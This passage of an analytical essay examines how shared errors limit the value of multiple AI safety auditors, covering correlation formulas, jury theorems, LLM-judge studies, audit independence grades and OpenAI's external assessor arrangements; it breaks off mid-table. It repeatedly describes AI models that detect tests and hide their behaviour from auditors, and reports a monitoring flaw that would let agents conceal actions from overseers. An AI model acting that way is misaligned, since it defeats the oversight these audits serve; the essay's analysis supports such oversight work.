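The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each auditor's error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average error of m independent auditors would have variance σ²/m, and setting the two equal gives the effective number of auditors, m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ.

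| Error correlation | 3 auditors | 5 auditors | 9 auditors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.44 | 1.60 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
| 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Nine auditors whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 are worth about as much as two independent auditors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports roughly the same result for a panel of nine language models.

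The formula holds for simple averages of numerical estimates, such as estimates of how often a model attempts sabotage, if the estimates are unbiased, equally precise and equally correlated. If every auditor underestimates the danger by the same amount on every system, the average does too, however high the effective number is. For majority votes, the formula is at best a rough guide.

The formula also requires the correlation between errors, which may differ from the correlation between estimates. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, with an average correlation of 0.60 between judges. Putting 0.60 into the formula would make the 13 equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. But some of that correlation may arise because the judges were accurate. If two experts' estimates each have a correlation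 of 0.9 with the truth and their errors are independent, their estimates have a correlation of 0.81 with each other, even though neither expert is redundant.

### When auditors follow a leader

A panel can depend heavily on a non-voter, such as a famous laboratory whose report every auditor has read. Boland, Proschan and Tong added this kind of "opinion leader" to Condorcet's theorem in 1989, and *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates their model into ordinary correlations. Applied to audits, the model assumes that each auditor copies the leader's verdict with probability π and otherwise judges independently, with skill p.

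If the leader is right, each auditor is right with probability π + (1 − π)p. If the leader is wrong, each auditor is right with probability (1 − π)p, because only those who judge alone can be right. In a very large panel, the share of correct votes will be close to this probability. The majority therefore overcomes the leader's error only if (1 − π)p is more than one half, which means that

π < 1 − 1/(2p).

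The threshold is about 17% for auditors with 60% skill, 29% for those with 70% and 44% for those with 90%. Above the threshold, a very large panel reaches the same verdict as the leader, whether or not the leader is right.

Suppose the auditors and the leader are each right 60% of the time, and each auditor copies the leader 30% of the time. A panel of five is right 65.8% of the time, a panel of 101 only 62%, and still larger panels approach 60%. The larger panels do worse because they rarely outvote a mistaken leader by luck, as a small panel sometimes does.

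Karge shows that the correlation between votes is π² when the leader and the auditors are equally skilled, which is only 0.09 here. The effective-number formula is much too optimistic in this case, because it describes averages of estimates, while a majority vote ignores the size of the majority. The formula would make the 101 auditors worth ten independent ones, and a majority of eleven independent auditors with 60% skill is right 75% of the time.

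Copying can improve accuracy if the leader is much better than the followers. If the leader is right 90% of the time, the same panel of five is right 81% of the time, compared with 68% for five independent auditors. The decision-maker would do better still by asking only the leader.

### Jury theorems with correlated votes

Majority voting can still help when votes are positively correlated. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews Krishna Ladha's extension of Condorcet's theorem to such votes. Ladha's 1992 paper gives conditions on average skill and overall dependence under which the majority is right more often than the average voter. In 1993 he treated shared information as a random factor that affects all voters alike. The majority still does better than an individual under broad conditions, but its advantage shrinks as the correlation rises.

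Ladha also found that negative correlation between groups can make a majority more accurate, even if some voters are poorly informed. For example, suppose that three auditors are each wrong about a different third of all systems. Each is right only 66.7% of the time, but two of the three are right about every system, so the majority is always right. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 74.1% of the time. A panel can aim for this effect by choosing teams whose methods have different blind spots. The effect is limited in larger panels, since the average correlation among nine auditors can't fall below −0.125.

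Pairwise correlations do not determine how accurate a majority is. Braha and de Aguiar credit Kaniovski with this point in a 2010 paper. For example, three auditors might each be right 70% of the time, with no correlation between any two of them. If they are fully independent, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. Without any change in those correlations, the figure can be as high as 91%, if all three are right in 28% of cases, exactly two in 63% and none in 9%, or as low as 73%, if all three are right in 37% of cases, exactly two in 36% and exactly one in 27%.

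The effect of correlation also depends on the voting rule. *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2009) proves that positive correlation makes a correct verdict less likely if the required number of votes is below a certain quota, and more likely if it is above. For five auditors who are each right 70% of the time, going from independence to perfect correlation reduces the accuracy of a simple majority from 83.7% to 70%. But if all five must agree before the panel reports anything, its chance of reporting the correct answer rises from 16.8% to 70%, and its chance of reporting a wrong one rises from 0.2% to 30%.

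Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem has a more believable conclusion than Condorcet's. They assume that votes are independent only once the "problem" is fixed, meaning the true answer and all the evidence, theories and circumstances that the voters share. Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on easy problems, but other problems are difficult because the shared evidence misleads people. The theorem also assumes that problems on which a voter has a 70% chance of being right are at least as common as those on which the chance is 30%, and likewise for any other two chances equally far above and below one half.

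Under these assumptions, larger groups are more reliable than small ones but still fallible. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of easy problems plus half the share of problems on which voters do exactly as well as a coin toss. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, the limit is 80%. Without the assumption about skill, larger groups can be less reliable than small ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a counterexample in which voters are right 99% of the time on half of the problems and 49% of the time on the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but a very large group is right only about 50% of the time because it gets nearly all the difficult problems wrong.

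In one example that meets the assumptions, auditors are right 70% of the time on the 80% of systems that are easy to judge and 30% of the time on the rest, so they are right 62% of the time overall.

| Panel size | Majority right if errors were independent | Majority right with shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 70.2% |
| 11 | 79.6% | 75.3% |
| Very large | 100% | 80% |

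The difference is small for five auditors, which may be why people overlook it, but it is much larger when the panel agrees. If all eleven auditors give the same verdict, a calculation that assumes independence gives a 99.5% chance that the verdict is right. The correct figure is 80%, because unanimity usually means either that the system was easy to audit and everyone was right, or that it was difficult and everyone was wrong.

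*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that very large groups can still reach the truth with a suitable voting rule if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. That condition might hold for auditors who share methods only with a few close colleagues, but it does not hold for a panel examining a model able to fool all of them.

### What three reports of 80% are worth

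Dependence has the same effect on credences. With a 50% prior, three reports of 80% justify a combined credence of 98.5% if the auditors have separate evidence, but only 80% if they all correctly interpreted the same test results. The average is 80% in both cases.

Extremizing is a way to correct averages that are too cautious. It pushes the average away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. If the auditors' evidence is normally distributed, equally informative and equally correlated once the truth is fixed, the right factor is the effective number of auditors:

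| Error correlation | Factor for three auditors | Three reports of 80% justify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 88.9% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 80.0% |

The same calculation works with weights. The decision-maker multiplies each auditor's log-odds by 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) and adds up the results as before.

Research on averaged probabilities supports the distinction between separate and shared evidence. Broomell and Budescu cite work by Wallsten and Diederich showing that adding judges makes the average better at separating true claims from false ones, provided that their judgments are independent given the truth. If the judges share one underlying probability and differ only by random noise, adding more of them does not bring this improvement. Johnson and colleagues found that when judgments are partly correlated, the average still improves, but more slowly as dependence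 increases.

Extremizing is dangerous when the factor comes from a different kind of panel. Suppose a company has learned from auditors with separate evidence that a factor of 3 works well. Three new auditors, who have all read the same logs, each report a 20% chance that a system is unsafe. Extremizing turns this into 1.5%. If the company's threshold for holding back is 10%, it will release a system that it should have held back.

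A low base rate causes a different problem. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 10% and three auditors with separate evidence each report 30%. Each has found signs of danger, and their combined evidence justifies 86%. Multiplying the log-odds of their average by 3, which pushes it away from 50%, gives 7%, which is lower than the prior. The factor should apply to the change in log-odds from the prior.

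### Weights that allow for dependence

If the three weak auditors in the five-auditor panel use the same test and always give the same verdict, they win every vote when each auditor has one vote, and the panel's accuracy falls from 87.7% to 60%. The log-odds weights from the previous section largely prevent this, and the weighted majority is still right 91.8% of the time. If instead the two strong auditors always agree, the weighted majority is right 90.0% of the time, as often as one strong auditor alone.

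In both cases the old weights still pick the best answer, but they can make it look far too certain. Suppose the prior is even, and the two strong auditors flag a system while the three weak ones do not. Assuming independence gives a 96% probability of danger. If the strong auditors always agree, they supply only one auditor's worth of evidence, and the correct probability is 73%.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses an Ising model to account for dependence between judges. The model assigns a probability to every pattern of votes, based on how readily each judge votes yes and how strongly each pair tends to vote together or apart. If the pair effects are the same whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with parameters that allow for the dependence. If the pair effects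 depend on which answer is true, the best rule must also score pairs of votes, so two flags together may count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested these rules with six language models as judges. The rule with state-specific pair effects was right 90% of the time on the relevance of search passages, 79% on toxic comments and 68% on the accuracy of summaries. A weighted majority that assumed independence was right 82%, 72% and 61% of the time. The method learned the pair effects from between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. A panel of five auditors has ten pair effects to estimate in each state, and few panels will examine a thousand AI systems together.

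Dependence can also reverse the best verdict. In one of the paper's examples, the first of three judges votes no and the other two vote yes. Given the judges' individual error rates, yes has a 96.8% probability of being correct if the judges are independent, but only 3.8% under their actual dependence. The second and third judges rarely vote yes together, and this pattern of votes is 25 times as likely when the true answer is no. However, two of the judges are worse than chance and the pattern occurs only about once in 400 cases, so the example doesn't show that such reversals are common.

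The paper also proves that the problem can arise when every judge is better than chance. In its model, the judges sometimes converge on the wrong answer, and a rule that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. Adding judges doesn't fix this, but a rule that accounts for the dependence between judges becomes almost perfectly accurate as the panel grows.

Suppose five auditors each raise false alarms on 30% of safe systems, independently of each other. Of the unsafe systems, 70% reveal the danger and are flagged by all five auditors, while 30% detect the tests and are flagged by none. Each auditor is then right 70% of the time on both safe and unsafe systems. If safe and unsafe systems are equally likely beforehand and all five auditors find no problem, assuming independence gives a 1.4% probability of danger. The correct figure is 64%, because unsafe systems get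 five clean reports 30% of the time, but safe ones only 17% of the time, since at least one auditor usually raises a false alarm. Real systems are unlikely to divide so cleanly into those that every auditor flags and those that none does. Still, a decision-maker who knows that some models detect tests should be suspicious when auditors who often raise false alarms all find nothing.

### Does dropping the dependent auditors solve the problem?

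Keeping one auditor from each group of similar ones and dropping the rest is correct for exact duplicates, and it often saves money with little loss of information. With an error correlation of 0.44, reducing a panel from nine auditors to five lowers the effective number only from 1.99 to 1.81. In Kohli's panel of language models, the same reduction lowered it from 2.18 to 1.96. But the remaining five are as correlated as before, and anyone who adds up their log-odds at full value will still be far too confident. The decision-maker therefore still needs to correct for dependence.

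Dropping auditors based on correlation alone can also remove the wrong people. Noise lowers correlation, so this rule favours careless auditors. Broomell and Budescu discuss a formula by Robin Hogarth in which the experts' average accuracy and the average correlation between them influence the group's accuracy equally. A panel should therefore consider both before dropping anyone.

Some auditors are useful because their judgments are statistically dependent on those of other auditors. Three auditors who are each wrong about a different third of systems reach 100% accuracy by majority vote. Dropping one of them and settling ties by coin toss lowers accuracy to 66.7%. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a panel can find the right answer even when each judge is no better than a coin toss. In their model, the judges agree strongly when the true answer is yes and much less when it is no,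 so the strength of their agreement reveals the answer, with an error that approaches zero as the panel grows. A rule that kept only skilled judges would have dropped them all. Similarly, a team that runs the usual test on a system known to be safe, as a control, learns nothing about the new system but can show how much of another team's finding comes from the test itself.

Dropping near-duplicate auditors is still a sensible shortcut when there are too few past cases to estimate how much their judgments depend on one another. A panel can often do better by keeping everyone and giving each group of similar auditors, together, the weight of a single member. If the three weak auditors use the same test, they can share one weight of 0.41.

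Neither approach helps if the same thing misleads every auditor. When a model hides its behaviour during tests, cutting the panel from nine auditors to one still leaves that auditor misled. Auditors then need a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the model's internal workings or records of its behaviour in ordinary use.

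## How independent AI safety auditors are in practice

Researchers know much more about shared errors among AI judges than among human auditors. They can give nine models a thousand questions with known answers and count how often the models get the same ones wrong. Human teams examine few AI systems, and often nobody learns whether their verdicts were right. The evidence about human auditors therefore comes mostly from contracts, disclosures and public disputes.

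### Nine AI judges, about two votes

Kohli tested nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three sets of 1,000 short language problems. In two sets, the models had to say whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they had to choose the better of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each problem, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

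In the first set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The figures for the other two sets were 2.35 and 2.48. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first set, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges.

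Kohli also had the models choose the better of two chatbot answers and estimated how accurate the majority would have been if the models' errors had been independent. For the three language sets, the estimate allows for some items being harder than others.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single model | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two texts, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
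| Relation between two texts, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Better of two hypotheses | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two chatbot answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single model matched or beat the panel on every task, but a user would need the correct answers to know which model was best.

Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. In the first set, two models from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

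Kim and colleagues had already found shared errors in a larger study of more than 350 models, *Correlated errors in large language models* (2025). Kohli cites their finding that on some benchmarks models agree on wrong answers 60% of the time, presumably counting only questions that both models got wrong. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time.

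More complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. In the first set, weighting each model by its accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes without knowing the correct answers. It closed about a tenth of the gap to independent voting on the two-hypothesis task, but did worse than a simple majority in the first set. Weights based on the correlations closed a fifth of the gap on the chatbot task but lowered accuracy on the two-hypothesis task.

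Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. That seems too strong, since Balasubramanian and colleagues recovered some accuracy with rules that account for dependence. But those rules needed far more past cases than safety auditors will have.

### What language tests can show about audits

Classifying short texts is very different from auditing an AI system. Kohli gave every model the same text and nearly the same instructions. Audit teams can design their own tests and follow up on what they find, which could make them more independent than the nine models. They could also be less independent, because a model that detects a test may mislead every team, whereas nobody wrote the texts to deceive the judges. The correlation of 0.39 is therefore not an estimate for safety audits, where the true figure could be higher or lower.

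Some of the models' "errors" may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous texts. But this can't be the main explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison is biased in the humans' favor because the correct answer was defined as whatever most annotators said, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct. This doesn't apply to safety audits, where a system can be dangerous even if every auditor calls it safe.

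The experiment does show that a panel's AI judges may not be independent even if different companies built them. This already matters for human teams that delegate reading to AI agents, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. Two teams that rely on similar agents may overlook the same passage in the logs, even if their staff never meet.

### Grading an audit's independence

Auditing codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of money and relationships. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. Their scheme is for audits of AI agents, including audits by other AI agents.

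| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Model family, tools and hosting | The audited system |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or the AI provider |
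| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud host | The provider, but only before the record is signed and witnessed |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No component that learned from data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a company won't disclose which models and tools it used, the audit gets at most a 1 for shared components.

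Ghanem and Al-Bander model how shared components lead an AI auditor to miss the same faults as the system it audits. They assume that the system misses 10% of its own faults and that the auditor would also miss 10%. If these misses were independent, 1% of faults would escape both. In their model, the figure is 1.41% when the two share no learned component, 4.91% when the auditor uses another vendor's model, and about 9% when the auditor comes from the same model family.

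Nobody has measured these rates in real audits. The 4.91% is based on Kohli's panel, whose number of effective votes Ghanem and Al-Bander round to two. The 1.41% is based on a figure from an industrial safety standard for electronics, and the value for a shared model family is an assumption. The ranking is plausible, but the exact numbers deserve little trust.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also asked whether the minimum is the best way to combine the three grades. For all 64 combinations, they calculated how likely the audit is to catch and report the type of fault it handles worst. Averaging the grades gave too much credit in more than nine cases out of ten. For example, an auditor might have a regulator's mandate and tamper-proof evidence but use the same model as the audited system. Its average grade would be 2, although it would miss nearly everything the system missed. The minimum gave too much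 credit in about a quarter of cases. Multiplying the grades did so in about one case in six but gave too little credit more often than the minimum did.

They keep the minimum mainly because it is easy to read and identifies the weakest point. But it hides large differences between audits. Among audits with an overall grade of 1, the chance of catching the worst-handled type of fault ranges from zero to 52%, so a reader should ask for all three grades.

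In the same model, an internal team with a different vendor's AI and well-protected records does about six times as well as an outside firm that uses the audited company's family of AI models. The people in the model only pass on what their AI finds, so the result is a good argument against using the audited AI as the auditor, but it is little evidence about outside experts who investigate for themselves.

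The grades for control and evidence also make sense for human auditors. A team that works from the developer's logs would get a 1 for evidence, however honest its members are, unless someone outside the company can verify that the logs are complete and unaltered.

### Auditors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the access an employee has, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise. Later that month, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published.

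According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August for a pilot review. They found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. So auditors who depend on a company for access can still find and report serious faults.

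The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November gave four organisations different tasks and different terms. thezvi quotes many of these terms from OpenAI and the assessors.

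| Assessor | What it examines | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and may withhold some material |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It has six weeks and cannot publish results about internal-only models |
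| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. To publish what employees say in interviews, Apollo must either establish the point independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally, although it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property.

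Critics say that assessors still have far less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that interviews with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

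The four organisations have different methods and tasks, which should make their errors less alike. But OpenAI decides which models, records and people they all have access to. If the only sign of a problem is a Slack conversation between two engineers that OpenAI doesn't share, all four will miss it.

Auditors also often share a lack of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says they often need at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Several teams with a week each can all end up running the same quick tests and none of the slow ones.

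### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December 2026, less than a month after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reply from Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. Chen called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI intended to give, and said the company was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while discussions were continuing.

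According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

Both accounts could be accurate, since Chen described how much Apollo could see of one training run, while Meinke objected that it could see only one run. The published terms partly support Meinke's complaint. OpenAI had promised access to "selected public and unreleased models" for the first stage of Apollo's work, so a single model would be less than it announced.

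Apollo could use a single run to check whether that run rewarded subversion, but not whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use, which Apollo is also supposed to assess. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. OpenAI may still widen the access, and Apollo's second report, which is meant to cover internal use, would have needed different material anyway.

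METR's assessment also focuses on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. If Apollo's access stays limited to the same run, both organisations will miss a problem that arose in a different run, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems. A decision-maker should also not count an inconclusive report as a clean one.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR discloses that it gets free access to AI products, but says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees and controls its own research methods, according to NPR. This removes the most obvious financial pressure, though METR still needs the companies to give it access. Accenture, whose evaluators work inside Anthropic, has a more conventional conflict of interest because another part of its business works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. NPR found that neither company's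 press release addressed this.

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* takes its main example of client pressure from the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Strict agencies lost business immediately, whereas the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl expects AI companies to choose auditors the same way, favouring speed and low cost.

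A company that shops around for auditors can get a misleading clean report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that each auditor flags 80% of unsafe systems and 20% of safe ones, independently of the others. A company hires up to three of them in turn and publishes only the first clean report. An unsafe system then gets a clean report 48.8% of the time, instead of 20% with one auditor. If the prior probability that the system is unsafe is 10%, a clean report from a single auditor lowers it to 2.7%, but a clean report obtained by shopping around lowers it only to 5.2%. Readers who don't know about the unpublished reports will be too confident that the system is safe. The company would lose this advantage if it had to disclose every audit it commissioned.

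Defenders of independent verification want the government to license the auditors. Scholl discusses a proposal by Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, and a similar one by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The government would set the safety outcomes that auditors must ensure, and it could revoke the licences of those who failed. AI companies that chose to take part would get some protection from liability. Freedman argues that this would keep technical findings separate from political decisions, and the auditors would compete to develop better tests. In Hadfield and Clark's version, auditors could also penalise a developer without having to drop it as a client.

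The threat of losing a licence answers Scholl if the regulator can detect leniency early. It would work for frequent, public failures but badly for rare catastrophes, because a lenient auditor could collect fees for years before anything went wrong. The rating agencies were lenient even though they too had government certification.

Random assignment would end auditor shopping. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. This objection seems weaker than his main argument, since a regulator could still reward the auditors who find the most faults in systems whose faults it already knows.

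The rating agencies are an imperfect comparison for organisations like METR and Apollo, which are not competing to sell the cheapest certificate. An auditor who wanted to please a client would be unlikely to complain publicly, as Apollo did. A company can still put pressure on such groups by deciding whom to invite back, and it may not have to act on what they find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings it classified as significant risks, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, but outsiders can't verify that.

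### Shared blind spots and random mistakes

More auditors help when their mistakes are random. If one tired analyst misreads a transcript, a second will probably read it correctly. But hiring more auditors under the same conditions does not remove a bias they all share.

Suppose that a company has four training runs and a 10% chance that one of them, equally likely to be any of the four, has produced a dangerous model. Each auditor sees one run, detects 80% of the dangers in it, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time if it contains none. These errors are independent. If every auditor finds no problem, the remaining probability of danger is:

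| Auditors and access | Probability of danger after clean reports |
|---|---|
| One auditor, one run | 8.2% |
| Four auditors, all on the same run | 7.7% |
| Any larger number, all on the same run | 7.7% |
| Four auditors, each on a different run | 2.3% |

The three extra auditors add almost nothing if they see the same run as the first auditor, but they help a lot if they see the other three runs. A company that wants a more reliable answer should therefore widen its auditors' access before adding more auditors.

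Seeing more runs may not be enough if the model detects tests and hides its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to the model's internals. Apollo would benefit from more access, but its argument is sound.

It is hard to tell from pairs of auditors how much of their error comes from a shared blind spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who credit this point to Toeda, compare two explanations for the same data, in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is about 0.44. If some faults are invisible to everyone and the reviewers' other misses are independent, nine reviewers together still miss 4.6% of faults, and adding more barely helps. If faults differ only in how hard they are to find, nine reviewers together miss 0.9%, and the figure keeps falling as more join. The explanations predict different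 results only for groups of three or more, so comparing auditors only in pairs cannot be used to determine which is true.

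## How to find out which auditors are skilled

Weighting auditors by skill requires a record of which past verdicts were right, and in AI safety that record hardly exists. If a company holds back a system because an auditor flagged it, nobody learns whether the system would have done harm, so false alarms are almost never discovered. Some missed dangers are discovered when a released system causes harm, but if nothing goes wrong for a year, the auditor who passed the system may have been right or just lucky.

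A short record is also weak evidence of skill. Over ten cases, an auditor who is right 80% of the time has a 38% chance of scoring at least as well as one who is right 90% of the time. Skill also depends on the kind of fault. A team that is good at finding security holes may be poor at spotting deception, and only two or three of its ten past cases may have involved deception.

Credentials could be used instead, but there is little evidence that they identify skilled auditors. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers did significantly better on technical questions. This shows a difference between professionals and beginners, but not which professionals are best. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues ran a trial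 with 25 human auditors of varying experience, described in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026). They found that combining reports uncovered more problems, and thought it possible that auditors with more research experience would do better.

### Test cases with known answers

The most direct method is to give auditors cases whose answers the examiner already knows. Cooke formalized this in 1991 as the classical model. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) lists the model's uses, including volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and sea-level rise.

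The experts answer numerical "seed" questions alongside the real ones. For example, an examiner who has already run a coding test on a certain model thousands of times might ask AI auditors how often the model cheats on it. For each question, the expert gives the three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

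The calibration score measures how well the results fit those percentages. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of N true values that fell into the four ranges, and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares, the examiner calculates

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For 20 seed questions, it falls steeply as more true values land outside the expert's 90% range:

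| True values in the four ranges | Outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 of 20 | 0.006 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Calibration usually affects the weight more, because halving the width of every range adds only about 0.6 to the information score, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. The examiner chooses the minimum that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

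Researchers disagree about whether these weights are better than equal ones. Cooke and Goossens used 45 studies to compare them with equal weights and with relying on the best expert alone. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* criticizes this comparison for judging the results by the product of calibration and information, which is what Cooke's method rewards, and for using the same seed questions that had set the weights. A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the questions and score them on the rest. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 and found no clear advantage for Cooke's weights. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke found with newer studies that performance weights usually still did better, though by less than on the original questions.

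Critics also point out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so experts can sometimes score better, on average, by reporting something other than what they believe. Ten seed questions, a common number, may also be far too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

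The answers to seed questions can also share a cause. If 20 test models all come from the same base model, one surprising property of that model can make a well-calibrated auditor wrong about most of them. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the seeds were dependent. In three real studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, the set carries no more information than about 15 independent questions, however many are added.

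Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tested a related method on language models and scored it only on questions that had not set the weights. They replaced Cooke's two scores with the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is 90% sure and wrong scores −2.30, while one that is 60% sure and wrong scores −0.92, so confident mistakes cost more. They set separate weights for each subject, using a fifth of its questions. The accuracies below are for MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam:

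| Method | Three strong models | Seven models of mixed quality |
|---|---|---|
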